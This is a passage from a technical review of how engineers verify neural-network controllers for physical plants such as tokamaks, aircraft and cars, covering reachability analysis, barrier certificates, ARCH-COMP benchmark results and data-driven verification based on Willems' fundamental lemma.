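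This plant has a large simulator, but it also has concise models that each cover a small part of its behaviour. Degrave and colleagues explain that engineers design conventional controllers for the same task using linearised models, which are simple approximations that hold near a chosen plasma configuration. One could in principle use such a model to check the network near each configuration, but not during the large movements between them.

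The team used learning mainly to save work. For each new configuration, conventional control requires calculating the coil currents in advance, designing several controllers that don't interfere with each other, and estimating the plasma's shape in real time. With the learned controller, engineers mostly change the reward. Degrave and colleagues say that existing methods could probably also have stabilised the two separate plasmas, but with much more effort. Georgescu (2022), in *Machine learning helps control tokamak plasmas*, likewise notes that traditional methods can produce the plasma configurations in Degrave and colleagues' paper.

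Other fusion groups have taken up the approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller trained in the simulator NSFsim and how to integrate it into DIII-D's existing control system. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites two works from 2026. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues demonstrated such control on DIII-D, and Zhang and colleagues worked on keeping the plasma's shape under large disturbances on EAST, a Chinese tokamak.

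Work on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak shows that researchers have some choice of model. The same 2026 paper cites Ding and colleagues, who used a simulation calibrated on experiments, and Guo and colleagues, who used a state-space model, which is usually a compact set of equations of the kind control engineers analyse. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) addresses the narrower task of controlling the plasma's height. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues learned a model of the plasma and used it to plan how to shut the plasma down. These are all research machines, so they provide evidence about experiments, not routine service.

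### A good model that is too slow or too large to use online

Model predictive control uses a plant model while the plant is running. At every step, the controller predicts the results of many possible sequences of commands, picks the best sequence that stays within the safety limits, carries out the first command in it and repeats the calculation. This can take too long on a small industrial computer. One solution is to run the calculation in advance for many situations and train a network to imitate the answers.

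CERN has a network of this kind for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider. The engineers probably wanted to replace the original controller for speed, though Fink and colleagues don't give a reason. A plant model did exist, because the network learned from a controller that contained one.

CERN did not use that model for the properties it checked on this network. One was whether the network could ever command a fan speed in a given range. A verification tool can try to prove that every possible input gives a speed outside that range. If the proof fails because the tool finds an exception, the exception is an input for which the network commands a speed in the range. This is an open-loop check, so it doesn't show whether the water stays cool enough. Fink and colleagues point out that a closed-loop check needs the plant's equations in a form that the method for analysing the network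 can handle. A model written for predictive control may not be in such a form.

The ACAS Xu networks had a similar origin. They replaced a lookup table that was too large, which engineers had computed from a model of aircraft encounters. A concise plant model was also available, and Bak and Tran used one to search for collisions.

### Inputs that resist modelling

When a controller relies on a camera, the process it controls can lack a concise model even if the plant is simple. Tolat and Widrow trained a network to balance a pole using pairs of 5-by-11-pixel pictures taken 100 milliseconds apart. Two pictures are enough to show where the pole is and how fast it is moving. The pole obeys textbook equations, but proving that the loop is safe would also require knowing what picture the camera produces for each position of the pole.

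A drawing of a pole on a blank background is easy to model. A real camera's picture also depends on the light, the weather, dirt on the lens and everything else in view, and nobody has a short description of all that. The missing model is of the sensor and the scene, and even a perfect plant model would not supply it.

Indirect measurements are sometimes easier to handle than this. The TCV network has to infer the plasma's shape from other measurements, but Degrave and colleagues could model the sensors, including their delays and noise, and they put that model in the simulator.

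### Controllers that were hard to design despite a model

Several cases fit none of the four groups, because the engineers had a model and still found it hard to design a controller from it. Monaco, Ward and Barto (1997), in *Automated Aircraft Recovery via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to return a simulated F-16 fighter to level flight. Their plant model was

x' = Ax + Bu + b + N(x),

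where x contains quantities such as pitch rate and airspeed, u contains the positions of the control surfaces, and A, B and b are known numbers for the aircraft. N covers the nonlinear effects of rotation and gravity. The model also limited how far and how fast the control surfaces could move.

The learned part chose how hard to push or pull the stick, while a conventional controller moved the control surfaces. The learned part lost one point for every time step until the aircraft was level. After about 72 hours of training, it recovered from pitch angles 45 degrees from level in 11 to 12 seconds. An earlier version kept overshooting and would have oscillated around level flight forever. The team fixed this by giving it a more detailed description of the aircraft's state.

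The deciding reason for using learning was that the controller had to keep the acceleration at the pilot's seat between −1.5 g and 3.5 g. Monaco and colleagues say that such constraints can be difficult or impossible to put in a form suitable for standard optimisation methods. These limits are simple to state as a safety requirement, though, and the model includes the quantities needed to check them. A problem can be hard to solve by conventional design without being hard to specify for verification.

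Werbos describes a more extreme example, the National Aerospace Plane, which was meant to fly into orbit but was never built. Its engineers had a nonlinear model, but said it took millions of dollars to develop a controller that could merely stabilise the craft. A small company, Accurate Automation, turned the model into a video game and slowed it down until people had a chance of flying it. Only a few players could land consistently. The company trained a network to copy recordings of those players, and the network stabilised the simulated craft in all the company's tests. The model was available throughout, but nobody could find out how accurate it was without a real aircraft to measure.

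He also reports that Ford trained engine controllers on many data streams, and explains how a simulation can supply such streams, each with different assumptions about the plant. The controller then learns to handle a range of possible plants. Werbos, an advocate of these methods, claimed that only controllers developed this way had affordably achieved ultralow emissions in road tests of a US manufacturer's cars. The engineers' problem here was uncertainty about the numbers in a model.

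### How often the model was missing

These cases include eleven distinct controllers, counting three for the pole (simulated, physical and seen through a camera) and two for DIII-D. A complete lack of a model was not the reason for using any of them. The tearing controller comes closest, because its designers had no physics model fast enough to work with and the cause of the instability was partly unknown. Only the physical pole's controller demonstrably learned without any model, although textbooks give the pole's equations.

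The model's size is an obstacle in three of the eleven cases: the two DIII-D controllers and the one at TCV, where linearised models partly help. The model's accuracy is in doubt in at least four: the tearing controller, the TCV controller, the aerospace plane and Ford's engines. It would also be in doubt for an aircraft damaged in flight, because the old model no longer fits. For most of the rest, a proof could start from an explicit plant model, although the pole seen through a camera would also need a model of the images.

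These eleven published cases are not a representative sample, and the selection probably makes models look more common than they are. Reinforcement learning usually takes many failures, which could damage a real aircraft or furnace, so researchers tend to use it where they have a simulator. Plants without a simulator are more likely to get controllers that copy skilled operators or learn from old records, as in the industrial work that Sammut reviewed. The claim that a model is missing may be true more often for these plants.

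For controllers trained in simulation, the claim that no model exists is usually too strong. The simulator is itself a model, so the controller can be checked against it, even if the simulator is too large for a proof or wrong in places. The more common difficulty is showing that the simulator is close enough to the real plant for the results of the check to apply there.

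## Proofs about learned controllers when a plant model is supplied

For most of the published controllers, someone already had a plant model or could write one. Given the model, publicly available tools can check a neural network in a closed loop for small plants, often within seconds. Most of these tools compute the reachable set. The main alternative is to find a barrier certificate, a function whose zero level separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and is never crossed by any trajectory.

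### Computing the reachable set

A digital controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command until the next reading. A reachability tool works through the same cycle:

1. Enclose all the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the shape.
3. Advance the plant equations by one control period, for every state in the shape and every command within the bounds, and enclose everything the plant can pass through on the way.
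4. Check whether this enclosure touches an unsafe state. If it doesn't, use the states at the end of the period as the new starting shape and repeat.

Most nonlinear equations cannot be solved exactly, so for step 3 the tools typically approximate the motion by a polynomial and add an interval guaranteed to contain the error.

A standard test problem, in which one car follows another, appears in an early collection of such problems, *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019). The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The lead car suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. The starting shape covers gaps from 79 to 100 metres and a range of 0.2 m/s in each car's speed. The controller is a network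 with five layers of 20 neurons. It issues a command every 0.1 seconds, so the tool has to go through the cycle 50 times. In 2019 the proof took about five minutes on a desktop computer.

### How the error builds up

The enclosures usually include some states that the plant can't reach, which can make a safe loop fail verification. For example, in the one-variable plant x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t) with the network u = −0.5x and b = 1, the error halves at each step. If the error starts between −1 and 1 and the tool bounds the network separately, it finds a command between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges gives a new error between −1.5 and 1.5, because the sum includes combinations that never occur, such as x = 1 with a command of +0.5. The next round gives ±2.25, which breaks the requirement that the error stay below 2. The unstable loop with b = 5 has exactly these ranges, so this calculation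 can't distinguish a safe loop from an unsafe one.

In 2019, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues warned that simply combining a tool for differential equations with a tool for networks led to "severe overestimation errors". Better tools track how the command depends on the state. For x between −r and r, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5r. Applying these bounds to both neurons shows that the command is within 0.25r of −0.5x, so the new error is at most 0.75r. This bound is looser than the true 0.5r, but it is still less than r, so the enclosure shrinks and the proof succeeds.

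Another remedy is to split the starting shape and treat each piece separately. If we split the interval at zero, each ReLU is a straight line on each half and the bound becomes exact. But the computation needed grows quickly for plants with many state variables.

The excess also compounds, since each round starts from an enclosure that is already too large. If each round multiplies the width by 0.75 instead of 0.5, the enclosure is 58 times too wide after ten rounds. Sending commands more often usually works better on the real plant, but it makes the proof harder because it adds rounds.

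*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* addresses this conflict for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera pictures. Earlier work on the system assumed one command per second, and raising the frequency shrank the area in which existing methods could prove safety. The researchers analyzed the limiting case, in which control is continuous. They divided the states into cells, replaced the network in each cell with a linear approximation, and added a margin for the largest difference between the two.

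The taxiing aircraft had only two state variables, its distance from the centre line and its heading, but the proof also needed a model of the pictures. The researchers used a second neural network, which others had previously trained to generate an 8-by-16-pixel picture for any position and heading. The proof therefore covers only the pictures this network can generate.

### Barrier certificates

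A barrier certificate avoids the rounds altogether. Let x' = f(x) be the closed loop. The certificate is a differentiable function B that meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, B is decreasing along the trajectory, so ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0.

A trajectory from a starting state to an unsafe one would have to take B from zero or below to above zero. B changes continuously, so it would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out. The proof therefore holds for unlimited time.

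For the cruise-control car on a flat road, the speed error obeyed e' = −e/2. Suppose the error starts within 1 m/s of zero and must never exceed 2 m/s in magnitude. Then B = e² − 2 works. It is at most −1 at the start and more than 2 at every unsafe state. At the boundary, where B = 0, its rate of change is 2e·e' = −e² = −2. Unlike a Lyapunov function, B has to decrease only there.

Finding such a function by hand is much harder when f contains hundreds of neurons. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, automated the search in what they regarded as the first attempt to verify closed-loop models of this kind. Their plant was a car following a straight path at constant speed V. If d is the distance from the path and θ the angle between the path and the car's heading, their equations simplify to

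d' = V sin θ, θ' = −u,

where u is the turn rate that the network commands. The network had one hidden layer. They trained it by evolutionary search, which repeatedly varied the weights and favoured the versions that followed a test path most closely.

Tuncali and colleagues began searching for the certificate by simulating runs from random states. They looked for a quadratic function W of d and θ that was positive and decreased along every run. W is linear in its unknown coefficients, so each simulated point gave a linear constraint on them. They then used linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many linear constraints at once, to find candidate coefficients.

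A candidate W that fits the simulated runs may still fail at states between them. The team therefore used dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, to check whether W failed to decrease anywhere in the region between the starting and unsafe states. If dReal found such a state, the team simulated a run from it, added the resulting constraints to the linear program and solved it again. If dReal proved that no such state existed, they chose a level ℓ so that the ellipse W = ℓ enclosed all the starting states and excluded the unsafe ones. Two more dReal queries confirmed this, and B = W − ℓ was the certificate. The simulations could be crude because they were used only to suggest candidates.

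Tuncali and colleagues proved in this way that a car starting within 1 unit of the path and about 11 degrees of its direction never strays more than 5 units from the path or turns nearly at right angles to it. The procedure rarely needed more than three candidates. It took an average of 55 seconds for a network with 10 neurons, 35 seconds for 100, 746 seconds for 300 and 153 seconds for 1,000. The time depended more on how the solver happened to search than on the size of the network. The plant had only two state variables, which must have helped. The researchers cautioned that they had not yet tried the method on real designs.

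They also assumed that the deployed controller would compute what dReal computed, because MATLAB, which ran their simulations, and dReal may evaluate the network's exponential functions slightly differently. The proof also assumes a straight path, but they trained the network on a path with corners, where the errors jump. After a corner, the proof applies only if the new errors still lie inside the ellipse.

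### What current tools can prove

Since 2019, researchers have compared their tools on common problems in ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" that doesn't rank the entrants. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five tools and twelve plants with neural-network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover the same plants on the same type of server with four of those tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The 2026 results were:

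| Plant | State variables | Requirement | Result and run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s | All four tools proved it (0.1–3.2 s) |
| Cart steadied by a swinging arm, three controllers | 4 | Stay in a region for 20 s, or reach one within 5 s | Three tools proved it for all controllers, immrax for two (0.04–66 s) |
| Simple steered car | 4 | Reach a target within 10 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it (7–11 s) |
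| Aircraft avoiding an intruder vertically | 3, plus the previous advice | Stay 100 feet apart for 10 s | Proofs for some descent rates, violations for others (under 0.4 s) |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Stay in an angle range from 0.5 to 1 s | Three tools proved it (0.6–4.1 s), immrax found a violation |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | Stay within limits for 1 s or 0.4 s | CROWN-Reach (67 s) and JuliaReach (825 s) proved it for one, three tools found a violation for the other |
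| Simplified aeroplane | 12 | Stay within limits for 2 s | Three tools found a violation (2–7 s) |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | Avoid an unsafe region for 3 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it (3–7 s) |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Reach and hold an altitude within 5 s | CORA (33 s) and CROWN-Reach (58 min) proved it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | No tool solved it |
| Robot passing an obstacle, two controllers | 4 | Avoid it and reach the goal in 6 s | All four proved it for one (2–33 s), CORA and CROWN-Reach for the other (135–412 s) |
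| Pole on a cart | 4 | Be upright and centred from 8 to 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller starting region (227 s) |

Each network has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The quadrotor controller has three layers of 64 neurons, and the docking controller has two layers of 256. Researchers can analyse some much larger networks in isolation, so the difficulty comes from the network's repeated interaction with the plant.

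Progress on these problems has slowed. In 2025 the returning tools solved one more case than in 2024, and in 2026 the outcomes hardly changed, although JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. NNV, the fifth tool in 2025, solved no case that the others hadn't. It had to divide the single pendulum's starting region into 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for CROWN-Reach.

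The aeroplane model is less realistic than its twelve state variables suggest. The mass, the moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1, and the network commands forces and torques directly, so the model contains almost no aerodynamics. The tools also found a violation in this model, which requires only one bad trajectory. The quadrotor is the largest plant with a proof. Half its variables, the angles and rotation rates, start at exactly zero, and JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting region a hundred times narrower in each direction than the original.

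The cart-pole system has only four variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds takes 500 rounds. CORA succeeded after shrinking the starting region to 40% of its width in each dimension, which leaves less than 3% of its volume. For comparison, the tokamak controller at TCV issued 2,000 commands in a 200-millisecond experiment.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on the docking problem to its nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that rises with distance. The starting region probably also contributes. At the region's nearest corner, the highest starting speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a small overestimate violates the requirement. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting speeds.

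The way a controller is trained can make a proof about it much easier. One of the two robot controllers came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second. An engineer who intends to verify a network therefore has good reason to plan for verification during training.

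Small changes in the model can reverse a verdict. Three of the 2026 tools assumed that the single pendulum's controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and proved the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only handle a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum enters the required range too late. (For the rotating body, Sasaki and colleagues are inconsistent about immrax. Their table lists a violation and their text a proof.)

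In the aircraft problem, the assumption is about the pilot, who is part of the plant. The aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below, and the network's advice leaves the pilot a choice of accelerations. At an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved that the aircraft stay separated if the pilot always picks the middle value, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst. Both results are correct, but each holds only under its own assumption about the pilot.

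### Proofs for a range of plants

In nearly all these problems the plant's equations are exact, although engineers rarely know a real plant's mass or drag coefficient so precisely. The simple steered car is an exception. Its acceleration includes a disturbance of at most 0.0001, but JuliaReach treats even that as an unknown constant.

The usual way to include an uncertain parameter, such as the car's mass, is to treat it as another state variable that starts anywhere in its range and never changes. The tool then encloses the behaviour of every plant in the range. Each uncertain parameter adds a dimension, and the enclosures grow faster because they have more to cover. A parameter that changes during the run needs its own proof, because in plants with several state variables, a loop that is stable for every fixed mass can still become unstable if the mass changes.

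In keep-close validation, engineers choose a reference loop whose behaviour they already trust, such as a conventional controller on a nominal plant model, and prove that the learned loop stays within some distance of it. If the reference loop stays farther than that distance from every unsafe state, the learned loop is safe too.

For example, let the reference loop be r(t+1) = 0.5 r(t), starting between −1 and 1. Let the learned loop start at the same point, on a plant whose b may lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, and let the network's command differ from −0.5x by an error δ of at most 0.1. If g = x − r is the gap between the loops, then

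g(t+1) = (1 − 0.5b) g(t) + 0.5(1 − b) r(t) + b δ(t).

The first term is at most 60% of the old gap. The second comes from the difference between the plants and is at most 0.1, and the third comes from the network and is at most 0.12. The gap can therefore never exceed 0.22/(1 − 0.6) = 0.55. Since the reference stays within 1, the learned loop stays within 1.55, which satisfies the required bound of 2.

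The bound on δ and the range for b can be handled separately, since the first is an open-loop property that a network tool can check and the second is a claim about the plant alone. However, engineers often use a learned controller because they want it to do better than the conventional one, and the bound weakens as the controller departs further from the reference. The method also requires a trustworthy reference loop, which may not exist for a poorly understood plant.

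### Solving for the assumptions

A damaged aircraft is an especially difficult case because nobody can list all the ways a wing might break. Tiwari's *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* analyses a controller of a type that NASA had flown on a modified F-15. The controller contains a model of the undamaged aircraft and a neural network that learns in flight to correct for differences between the model and the actual aircraft.

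The controller compares the roll, pitch and yaw rates with those of a reference model, as in keep-close validation. Let e be the error in one of these rates and I its accumulated total over time. The actual aircraft behaves like the undamaged model plus an unknown term f for the damage, and the network produces an estimate of f. After substitution, the equations for the undamaged aircraft cancel out, leaving

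e' = −Kp e − Ki I + δ, I' = e,

where Kp and Ki are fixed gains and δ is the network's estimate minus f. The whole uncertainty about the damage now sits in one quantity.

Normally an engineer fixes the assumptions and asks whether the requirement follows. Tiwari left numbers blank in both, and also in the proof:

- assumption: δ² ≤ a
- guarantee: the error always eventually returns to e² ≤ c
- witness: V = e² + b I²

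The algebra program QEPCAD then found values, a = 1, b = 10 and c = 1, for which V falls at some minimum rate whenever the assumption holds and e² is above c. So if the network estimates the effect of the damage to within 1, the error keeps returning to within 1, regardless of the damage or the functions the network uses.

The result can be checked by hand. The rate of change of V is

V' = −2Kp e² + 2(b − Ki) e I + 2 e δ.

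The middle term can be positive and arbitrarily large unless b = Ki. With the gains that Tiwari lists, Ki is 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw, so the reported b = 10 matches none of them. The conclusion still holds if we set b = Ki for each axis. V then decreases whenever |e| exceeds |δ|/Kp. For an estimate within 1, this threshold is between 0.20 and 0.35, well below the guaranteed bound of 1. However, "always eventually" is a weak guarantee, because it allows the error to exceed 1 in between, with no limit on how far or for how long.

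Tiwari next dropped the assumption about δ and tried to prove that the error always eventually falls below a fixed multiple of δ. QEPCAD rejected this because V can decrease arbitrarily slowly. The proof succeeded for a weaker version, in which the error need only approach the bound in the limit, with e² ≤ 0.05 δ². The hand calculation confirms the coefficient 0.05 for roll, but the same argument requires 0.08 for pitch and 0.125 for yaw.

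Neither result shows that the network learns to estimate the damage well. A third analysis therefore included the rule that updates the network's weights and proved the combined system stable for any constant damage. The proof requires the network's basis functions, the quantities it weights and adds up, to be constant too. Tiwari calls this a strong assumption. The basis functions normally depend on the aircraft's motion, so they change whenever it manoeuvres.

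Tiwari also examined a related controller that estimates the damaged aircraft's parameters with recursive least squares, a standard method that updates an estimate with each new measurement. The estimates converge only if the measurements vary enough. In a constructed bad case, the estimate never improved. With 0.1% random variation in the data, it was still 10% off after 10,000 measurements. The flight-control model produced data close to this bad case, and rescaling the data made the estimates converge faster.

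### From the model to the real plant

Like every safety proof, CORA's three-second proof for the following car depends on assumptions, which here are empirical claims about two cars. It assumes that the acceleration approaches its commanded value with a time constant of half a second, that the air drag matches the model, that the sensors are exact, and that a new command arrives every 0.1 seconds. It also assumes that the lead car brakes with a command of −2 m/s², although a driver in an emergency brakes several times harder. Worn brakes or a wet road would make at least one of these assumptions false, and the proof would then give no assurance about the gap between the cars.

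Violations also depend on the accuracy of the plant model. A simulated collision may depend on a manoeuvre that the real car can't perform, so engineers have to check the collision against the real car before they reject the controller.

No finite number of measurements can prove the claims about the cars for every road and every year of wear, but a single measurement outside the model's range can refute them. Engineers can build the model from measurements and check during operation that it still holds.

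The proof makes the remaining question easier to investigate, because the question no longer involves the network. A team can measure how the brakes respond before the network drives the car. If they retrain the network, the measurements still apply and they only have to rerun the three-second computation, as long as the new version stays within the speeds at which they measured the brakes.

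## Proofs that use measured data in place of a model

Measurements of the brakes can be used to check whether an existing model still fits. A team without a model can try to base the proof on the measurements themselves, in one of two ways. It can fit a model to the data, bound the model's error, and verify the controller against the model for any error within that bound. Or it can prove, without choosing a model, that the requirement holds for every plant that could have produced the data. Researchers often call the second approach direct or model-free.

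### Two experiments on an unknown plant

Take the one-variable plant again, now with a disturbance w that can push the state by up to 0.1 at each step:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t).

The values of a and b are unknown. An engineer runs two one-step experiments. In the first she sets x = 1 and gives no command, and in the second she sets x = 0 and commands u = 1. Both experiments end at x = 1.0.

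The first experiment shows that a + w = 1.0, so a lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The second puts b in the same range. With the network's command u = −0.5x, each step multiplies the error by a − 0.5b, which lies between 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 and 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, so the loop is stable for every plant that fits the data. With the disturbance included, the new error is at most 0.65|x| + 0.1, so an error that starts within 1 stays within 1 and eventually settles to within about 0.29.

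Fitting a model first gives the same answer here. The fit is a = b = 1, and its one-step prediction is wrong by at most 0.1|x| + 0.1|u| + 0.1. Adding this error to the fitted loop's 0.5|x| again gives a bound of 0.65|x| + 0.1. Engineers often summarise the model's error in a single number, which weakens the result. For states within 1, that number is 0.25, and the proof then shows only that |x| settles to within 0.5.

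Two measurements seem very little evidence for a proof about all states, and most of the work is done by three assumptions. The first is that the plant is linear. Neither experiment combined a non-zero state with a non-zero command, so the data also fit

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + 4 x(t) u(t),

a plant that responds to commands with a strength of 1 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. Under the network, an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then −5.25, and keeps growing. A third experiment at x = 1 and u = −0.5 would expose this plant, but one can always write down another term that is zero at all three points.

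The engineer also assumed that the disturbance never exceeds 0.1. The proof works for any bound below one third, but if the disturbance can reach 0.4, then a could be 1.4 and b 0.6, and the error would grow by 10% per step. Further experiments could refute the bound, if no a and b fitted all the results, but they could never confirm it.

The last assumption is that the plant doesn't change, since the two ranges describe it only on the day of the experiments.

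### Fitting a model and bounding its error

When the form of a plant's nonlinear dynamics is unknown, engineers can fit a neural network to recorded states and commands. Dutta, Jha and colleagues did this in *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* and trained a second network as the controller. Both networks consist of ReLUs, so one tool could bound their combined output. The team used it to prove that the loop reaches a target region and stays there, for seven plants with two to four state variables. The easiest plant took about ten seconds. For the hardest, with three variables, proving that the loop reaches the target took 63 minutes, and proving that it stays took another 112.

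These proofs are about the fitted plant. Dutta and colleagues generated their data by simulating known differential equations, but they gave no bound on the difference between the equations and the fitted network, so their proofs establish nothing about the original plant. The effect of small one-step errors depends on the control loop. If the loop halves every deviation at each step, one-step errors of up to ε add up to at most 2ε, but if neighbouring trajectories separate by 20% per step, the errors can add up to about 187ε after 20 steps.

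Fresh data shows the fitted model's error only at the recorded states. A Gaussian process is a popular way to estimate the error at other states. It returns a prediction and an uncertainty for each state, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The engineer has to supply a prior guess at the plant's response, a model of the noise, and a kernel (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*). The kernel is a formula for how closely the responses at two states are related, so it determines how fast the uncertainty grows. If the real plant varies more abruptly than the kernel implies, the uncertainty is too small, and the data may not reveal this.

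Engineers can also use recorded data to build a Markov model with interval probabilities. They divide the states into cells and count how often the plant moves from each cell to each other cell. They turn each count into a range for the true probability, and then calculate the highest chance of reaching an unsafe cell that these ranges allow. If they record 1,000 independent steps from one cell and none ends in an unsafe cell, they can be 95% confident that the chance of moving from that cell to an unsafe one in a single step is below 0.3%. But if every cell has this bound, the chance of reaching an unsafe cell within 100 steps could be as high as 26%. The ranges for all the cells also have to be right at once, which takes more data. The model also treats the probabilities as the same wherever in a cell the state lies and however it got there. This is false for most plants, so engineers have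 to widen the ranges by an amount that depends on how much the plant's response can vary within a cell.

### Willems' fundamental lemma

Much of the direct approach goes back to a theorem about linear plants, now known as Willems' fundamental lemma. Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, asked when a single recording contains everything a plant can do. Cut the recording into overlapping excerpts of L steps. According to the lemma, every possible L-step behaviour of the plant is a weighted sum of these excerpts, provided that

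- the plant is linear and doesn't change over time,
- it is controllable, meaning that commands can steer it from any state to any other,
- the recording is exact, and
- the input is persistently exciting of order L + n, where n is the number of state variables.

The last condition is that the input must be persistently exciting of order L + n, where L is the length of the excerpts and n is the number of state variables. An input is persistently exciting of a given order if no fixed weighted sum of that many successive values is always zero. A constant input fails at order 2, since each value minus the next is zero. A sine wave fails at order 3, because any two successive values determine the next one. An input that varies at random will almost certainly pass if the recording is long enough. For a plant with four state variables and one input, and excerpts of 20 steps, the recording needs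 at least 47 samples. Willems and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the required order is greater than the length of the excerpts.

The two experiments above show the idea for a single step. If there is no disturbance, both results are exact. Any state and command (x, u) is x times the state and command in the first experiment plus u times those in the second, so the next state is x times 1.0 plus u times 1.0. For the network's command, this gives 0.5x. The calculation doesn't use a or b by name, but the two recorded results of 1.0 are their values.

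Yu, Talebi and colleagues (2021) later proved, in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control*, that weaker requirements can replace both controllability and the richness condition. It is harder to relax the requirement that the data be free of noise, which *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) points out. If a long recording contains noise, weighted sums of its excerpts can usually produce any sequence, including those that the plant can't follow. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (2022) replaces the yes-or-no richness condition with a measure of how rich the data are, which is meant to help with noisy data.

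### Model-free verification of a neural network

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems*, applied this idea to learned controllers. Their plant is x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k), where the matrices A and B are unknown and a neural network with known weights computes u. Their method needs K recorded steps, each containing a state, a command and the next state. They assume that the recordings are exact and that A and B stay fixed.

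The richness condition requires the matrix of stacked states and commands to have rank equal to the number of state variables plus the number of commands. Data recorded while the network controls the plant may not meet this condition. In the one-variable example, the network produces pairs such as (1, −0.5) and (2, −1), and the second is twice the first. These data determine a − 0.5b, which is enough to judge this network. But if a − 0.5b = 0.5, the plant could have a = b = 1 or a = 3 and b = 5. A retrained network with u = −0.2x would be stable on the first plant but would double the error at each step on the second. Engineers therefore usually have to vary the commands while recording.

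To prove stability, Wang and colleagues replace A and B with expressions in the recorded data, and each neuron with a sector bound. For a ReLU, this bound only requires the output to lie between zero and the input. They then look for a quadratic Lyapunov function using semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that standard software can solve. The sector bound can be too loose. For the two-neuron network, it allows any command between −x and 0. With a = 1 and a command of 0, an error would never shrink, so the method can't prove this loop stable, even though the actual network halves the error at each step.

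To prove safety, the method encloses the reachable set one step at a time. It can also check whether the loop always stays within a given region, which would give a proof for unlimited time.

They tried the stability test on a simulated car keeping to its lane, with four state variables and one command. The rank condition failed with fewer than five samples, but with five or more the method proved stability over almost the same region as a calculation from the true equations. The safety test did less well, proving safety for only two steps. The car started within 0.1 of the lane centre and had to stay within 2, but the computed bound on one side was about 0.10 after one step, 1.13 after two and 2.44 after three. The team attributes the general difficulty with longer periods to accumulating approximation errors.

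The other test was a pendulum with a controller of 128 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. Because the pendulum is nonlinear, the team took five samples within about 0.01 radians of the desired position, where the pendulum behaves almost linearly, and used them to prove local stability. Samples from such a small region can't show how far the stability extends. The example may also be easier than it looks, because in the equations as printed, the chosen angle of 3.14 is the hanging position, where friction would bring the pendulum to rest without any controller. The paper describes an inverted pendulum, so the printed equations may contain a sign error.

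The paper claims to verify the loop "without identifying the dynamics". This is true only in the narrow sense that the program never computes A and B as a separate step. The paper's equation (7) recovers both exactly by multiplying two matrices of data. Under these assumptions, the recorded data are equivalent to a plant model, which explains why the result matched the one from the true equations. The method saves engineers from deriving the car's equations by hand, but someone still has to establish that the car is linear, which is a claim about the plant.

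### Reachable sets for every plant that fits the data

Real recordings contain disturbances. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, allow for them if the engineer can supply a bound. Their basic algorithm does for many variables what the two ranges did for a and b:

1. Enclose the possible disturbances in a simple shape.
2. Compute a set of matrices that includes every A and B that could have produced the data with disturbances of that size.
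3. Apply all these matrices to the starting states, add the disturbance, and repeat.

In a test on a simulated linear plant with five state variables, using 30 data points from three runs, the computed sets always contained the true reachable sets, and the calculation took about 8 milliseconds. Two refinements gave tighter sets but took 12 and 20 seconds. The slower one also used the knowledge that some state variables don't affect others, which made its sets tighter still.

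The team also applied the algorithm to a nonlinear plant, a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. The algorithm still returned sets, but they did not contain all the states that the reactor could reach, so a proof that relied on them would have been invalid.

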